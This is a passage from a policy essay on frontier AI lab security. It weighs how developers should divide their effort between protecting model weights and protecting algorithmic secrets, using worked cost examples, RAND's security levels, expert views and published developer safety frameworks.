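They set the first term at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing roughly threefold a year. The third term is the 6.5 points per unit of log effective compute. The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has actually added about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, so each round of improvement produces a smaller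 one, and the acceleration fades unless the developer adds people or chips.

The 9% is uncertain because reported gains vary widely. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly four times. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

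They also expect some spurts of progress that don't last. AI helps most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making low-level code run faster on a chip. If that code already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Further progress would then depend on problems where AI helps less, such as designing architectures that work only at scale.

Below the threshold, stolen weights temporarily speed up a rival's research. Above it, the timing of a theft matters much more, because a small lead in models would keep growing and a rival that stole the weights later would start accelerating later.

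### How far has the shift towards weights gone?

A rough calculation shows what the research labour in stolen weights might be worth now. Suppose the leader's released model is 8 points ahead of the rival's best model, the average gap between closed and open models, and the rival closes that gap steadily over seven months. At 9% per point, the stolen model at first makes the rival's research

1.09⁸ ≈ 2

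times as productive as its own model would. Averaged over the seven months, the factor is about 1.4, which gives the rival roughly three extra months of research progress. If the leader never releases the model, the gap might be 13 points and take 11 months to close, as in the earlier example of an unreleased model. The table shows both cases, with a lower and a higher effect per point for comparison.

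| Effect on research of each extra point | Extra months from a released model | Extra months from an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 1 | 4 |
| 9% | 3 | 9 |
| 15% | 6 | 20 |

These figures are high estimates of what stolen weights are worth, because they assume that the rival has enough chips for the extra experiments and that doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. By comparison, stealing the methods directly saves a capable rival about as many months as the leader's unpublished methods are ahead, which was between four and ten months in the earlier examples.

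On the middle estimate, a released model's weights therefore help a rival's future research somewhat less than the leader's recipe does. They also give the rival a better model to use in the meantime, but that was true before AI did any research. An unreleased model's weights may already be worth about as much to the rival's research as the recipe. If weights become worth more than the recipe, it will most likely happen first with a research model that the leader keeps for itself.

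## How should defenders divide their effort between weights and secrets?

A developer with a limited security budget shouldn't automatically give the most money to its most valuable asset. It should spend each dollar where that dollar prevents the most expected loss:

loss avoided per dollar = (loss if stolen × fall in the chance of theft) / cost of the safeguard

An asset that is valuable but very hard to protect can therefore deserve less money than a cheaper one that is easy to protect.

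### Dividing a $50 million budget

Suppose a developer would lose $1 billion if its weights were stolen and $2 billion if its secrets were stolen, and each theft has a 40% chance of happening this year. Every $10 million spent protecting the weights halves the remaining chance that someone steals them, while every $10 million spent protecting the secrets cuts the remaining chance by only a twentieth. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published measured ones.

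| Spending on the asset | Loss avoided, weights | Loss avoided, secrets |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | $200 million | $40 million |
| Second $10 million | $100 million | $38 million |
| Third $10 million | $50 million | $36 million |
| Fourth $10 million | $25 million | $34 million |

With $50 million, the developer should spend $30 million protecting the weights and $20 million protecting the secrets, which avoids $428 million of expected loss. Spending it all on the secrets would avoid only $181 million, even though they are more valuable. The secrets would have to be worth about $2.8 billion before the developer should spend more on them than on the weights, and $10 billion before the first $10 million should go to them.

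A bigger budget changes the split. Once the developer has spent $30 million on the weights, additional money does more good protecting the secrets, and this holds over a wide range of spending because the returns from protecting secrets fall so slowly. With $130 million, the developer should spend $100 million on the secrets. The right split therefore depends on how well the developer already protects each asset.

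The best split also depends on whose losses count. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if the public never learns of a break-in, it may harm users and national security without harming the company. Suppose stolen weights would also do $3 billion of harm to the public. A government that counted this harm would want the developer to spend the whole $50 million on the weights.

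Experts also distinguish importance from cost-effectiveness when they rank security projects. More than 20 leaders and specialists ranked projects on both measures for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield weights, code and data while a chip processes them, came fourth for importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness, where a shared library of security tools and guidance came first. Standards for testing defences with simulated attacks came second, although some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells such tests.

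### Why secrets cost more to protect

A developer can keep its weights on a small number of guarded servers. RAND's 2024 benchmark for its second security level requires this and forbids copies on laptops. Brundage notes that almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, even among the developer's own researchers, who can query and fine-tune a model through a controlled interface. But researchers need to know a training method to improve it. They will describe it in their code, documents and messages, and remember much of it after they leave.

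Dean adapted RAND's levels for *AI 2027* and gave each a numerical test. To reach a given weight security level, a developer must have a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the same grade from stealing its frontier weights in under two months. To reach a given secrets level, it must have a 95% chance of keeping such an attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes of insights from the past month. A kilobyte is about 170 words of English.

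Dean compares this kilobyte with two terabytes of weights a month, and says stealing the secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth. The figures actually give

2 × 10¹² bytes / 10³ bytes = 2 × 10⁹

or two billion times less, so Dean understates his own point.

The size of the weights helps the defender. To move two terabytes in two months, a thief needs a steady three megabits a second, which is slower than most home internet connections. A developer could hold the outgoing traffic of a research cluster below that rate. This wouldn't work for a mass-market service, because sending 10,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million users takes about four terabytes of text a day. For such cases, Brundage suggests hardware and software at both ends of each data-centre cable that let through only approved kinds of data. Limits on traffic can't protect a secret that fits in a kilobyte, because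 an employee can memorise it.

The best protection for secrets may be to tell fewer people. Dean assumes that between 0.5% and 1% of the American staff with access to important recent secrets are leaking them to China, a rate he bases roughly on the Manhattan Project. At 1%, and if each person's loyalty is independent of everyone else's, the chance that a group contains no leaker is

| People with access | Chance that none is leaking |
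|---|---|
| 2,000 | almost zero |
| 200 | 13% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 30 | 74% |

The true rate is unknown, and good vetting should lower it. But the table explains why Dean expects the highest level of security to come later for secrets than for weights. It also supports Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* that secrets are defensible because only dozens of people at a company need to know how to implement any particular breakthrough.

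### RAND's five levels for insights

RAND has separate scales for weights (WSL1 to WSL5) and for algorithmic insights (ISL1 to ISL5). On both scales, a system at a given level should stop attackers of the same grade. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues organise the insight scale around compartmentalisation, dividing information so that each employee can reach only what their work requires. The table lists some measures each level adds.

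| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for insights | Burden on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important computers and networks | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Single professionals | Informal need-to-know sharing, staff training, exit procedures | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, sensitivity labels, monitoring for insider threats, no personal devices for research | Noticeable limits on how people work |
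| ISL4 | Most ordinary state operations | Isolated networks, encryption between compartments, shielded rooms, strict travel rules | Major changes to daily work and long preparation |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations | Cleared staff, separate suppliers for different compartments, no remote work, living quarters on site | Years of preparation, probably with government help |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe these burdens but don't estimate their cost. They think many developers may already meet the first two levels, and they compare the third to what security-conscious defence contractors do. The fourth and fifth would change how a company does research. At ISL5, for example, nobody in a top compartment may work in another one, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Security also takes priority over keeping systems running, so the rules allow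 no exceptions, even in an emergency.

A developer that thinks attackers are more interested in its weights than its insights might reasonably choose WSL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the insights. Each insight level includes the measures of the matching weight level, partly because a thief can infer some of a developer's methods from its weights, so the reverse choice would make little sense.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to stealing algorithmic insights, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier work on weights. Many safeguards therefore protect both assets, and a developer should count both benefits. A safeguard that prevents $30 million of loss on each asset is worth more than an equally expensive one that prevents $50 million of loss on the weights alone.

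The framework draws on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They largely agreed on what the two lowest levels should contain, the need for compartments and the importance of staff security. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as shielded or soundproofed rooms. Experts from intelligence mostly considered these essential for defending against a state, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money.

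The experts also disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth slowing research. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive. Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, so the group was probably better at judging which security measures would stop a spy than how much those measures would slow a laboratory.

### How much delay is security worth?

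The main drawback of security may be slower research. Brundage thinks no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He considers it untenable for a company to adopt measures that halve its speed or drive its researchers to a competitor. He also rules out security clearances for everyone at the leading American companies, because too many of their key people are not citizens.

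Aschenbrenner replies that a 10% slowdown may be bad for one company but good for the country if every company accepts it. He would rather the United States do research at 90% speed and keep the results than work at full speed and have all of its research stolen. He also thinks a government will eventually demand strict security, and that companies will lose less time if they introduce it gradually.

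Brundage and Aschenbrenner may both be right. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a rival that advances at the leader's normal speed, and that theft would wipe out this lead immediately. Security that prevented the theft but slowed the leader by 10% would set it back 1.2 months a year, so it would stay ahead for five years. If security halved the leader's speed, the lead would last only one year.

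This assumes that security preserves the whole lead, but a rival can also catch up without stealing anything. If security sets the rival back by only one month, a 10% slowdown cancels the benefit in ten months.

Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms as evidence that companies can keep such secrets. People have told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to destroy a firm's advantage, yet these firms stay ahead. But trading firms commonly bar departing employees from joining a competitor for months, which Californian AI companies generally can't do.

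Brundage concludes that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would probably cost too much, though some are worth guarding for a time. He would put the major joint effort into protecting weights. Part of his argument is that secrets are useful only to someone with computing hardware, which governments can control more easily than ideas. This argument holds for a rival state with few chips but is much weaker for one whose companies already have large clusters.

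He doesn't expect perfect security for weights either. He aims to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. That is still a high standard. The larger thief in the earlier example would need $14 billion worth of chips to match the leader's model with its own methods, while the strongest attackers RAND considers spend up to $1 billion on an operation.

### Secrets now, weights later?

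In 2024, Aschenbrenner wanted the strongest protection for secrets immediately and for weights only near AGI. But he thought work on weight security also had to start right away, because he expected it to require new hardware, redesigned data centres and many years of preparation.

Dean's estimate is shorter. He thinks a top-priority government effort could take a leading company from WSL3 to WSL5 in about 12 months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't recommend an order, but they advise any developer that may need the higher levels to start early on buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks.

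How long a defense takes to build can matter more than when the asset becomes critical. A developer that will need WSL5 in two years but takes three to build it will be exposed for a year even if it starts today. To protect secrets, it can introduce exit procedures and need-to-know sharing within weeks. It may therefore have to start on the weights first, even if it needs to protect the secrets sooner.

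The two dates have moved closer together since 2024. The rough estimate in the previous section suggests that the weights of an unreleased model may already help a rival's research about as much as the recipe. OpenAI's reasoning method, one of the secrets Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect, became public within months of o1's announcement. Strict security would therefore have been most useful while the work was still private.

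Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the security of secrets is probably more neglected than the security of weights. If so, developers may not yet have taken some of the cheapest steps to protect their secrets. Those steps would be worth the money even though complete protection would not be.

On this evidence, a leading developer should first complete the basic measures that protect both assets. It should then spend most of its additional money protecting the weights of its best models, especially unreleased ones, while strictly protecting a small set of unpublished methods. It can relax that protection when a method becomes public, so that fewer researchers work under restrictions. A developer that has already secured its weights against theft by states should spend more on secrets, as in the example with the larger budget.

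### Could better weight security encourage a race?

Some people worry that protecting weights could make countries race harder towards AGI. If the loser can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short advantage and losing is less of a disaster. Better security makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so each side has more reason to finish first.

Suppose each of two rival states assigns a value of 100 to being the only one with AGI, −100 to the other being the only one, and 0 to both having it. If the loser has an 80% chance of stealing the winner's model, winning is worth 20 on average and losing −20, a difference of 40. If security cuts the chance of theft to 20%, the difference rises to 160, so each state has four times as much to gain by winning.

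People who raise this objection generally present it as a possible side effect, not as a claim that weight security does more harm than good. Aschenbrenner's account suggests a reply. He argues that the most dangerous race would begin if a rival stole a model close to AGI, because a lead of a month or two would leave no time for safety, while a lead of a year or two would leave some. The reply holds only if the leader uses the extra time to be careful.

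The objection also applies to secrets, since guarding them makes a lead last longer too. It is mainly an argument about how much security is desirable overall, so it gives developers little reason to move money from weights to secrets.

Barnett and Scher raise a related concern, that security might prevent countries from seeing what their rivals are building. They consider a world in which states hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Security in that world would have to be at roughly RAND's level 3, strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to observe and disrupt each project.

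But Barnett and Scher also warn that stolen weights would spread dangerous models and make international agreements harder. They favour building the ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and they count security for both weights and secrets among the tools for this. States could keep some visibility into each other's projects by agreeing to inspections, which don't require leaving weights unprotected. Strict secrecy about research is probably harder to reconcile with visibility, because isolating research teams may hide what a project is trying to build, while locking down servers doesn't.

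### What developers have promised to protect

The current safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of a model's weights if the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security for the weights roughly in line with RAND's level 4 if a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, or could automate AI research. Neither recommendation mentions the theft of training methods.

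They are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It makes a more limited promise to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, which its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as partly meant to keep outsiders from obtaining the weights.

Anthropic also plans "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and reported in April that these projects had begun. It plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. This monitoring should help protect secrets as well as weights.

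Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its security measures as those that prevent anyone from taking or altering model weights without permission. Google DeepMind (2025) had explained this focus in an earlier update, noting that someone with the weights can remove most of a model's safeguards. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version raises the standard to "Level 2+" for models that people could misuse. This is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. But the framework lets the company accept a lower level if other developers apply that level to similar models.

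OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger security controls for models that reach its "High" capability level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists OpenAI among 12 developers with published policies, most of which set similar thresholds.

Such thresholds naturally lead developers to focus on weights, because they can test whether a finished model is dangerous but can't run the same test on a training method. Companies also have a commercial reason to hide their methods from competitors, even without a public promise to do so. Anthropic, for instance, removes sensitive training details from its published risk reports. A public promise is more necessary for weights, because much of the harm from their theft would fall on other people. It is also more necessary for secrets when the likely thief is a state that could use them to build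 dangerous models, since a company's commercial interest may not be enough to make it pay for ISL4 or ISL5.
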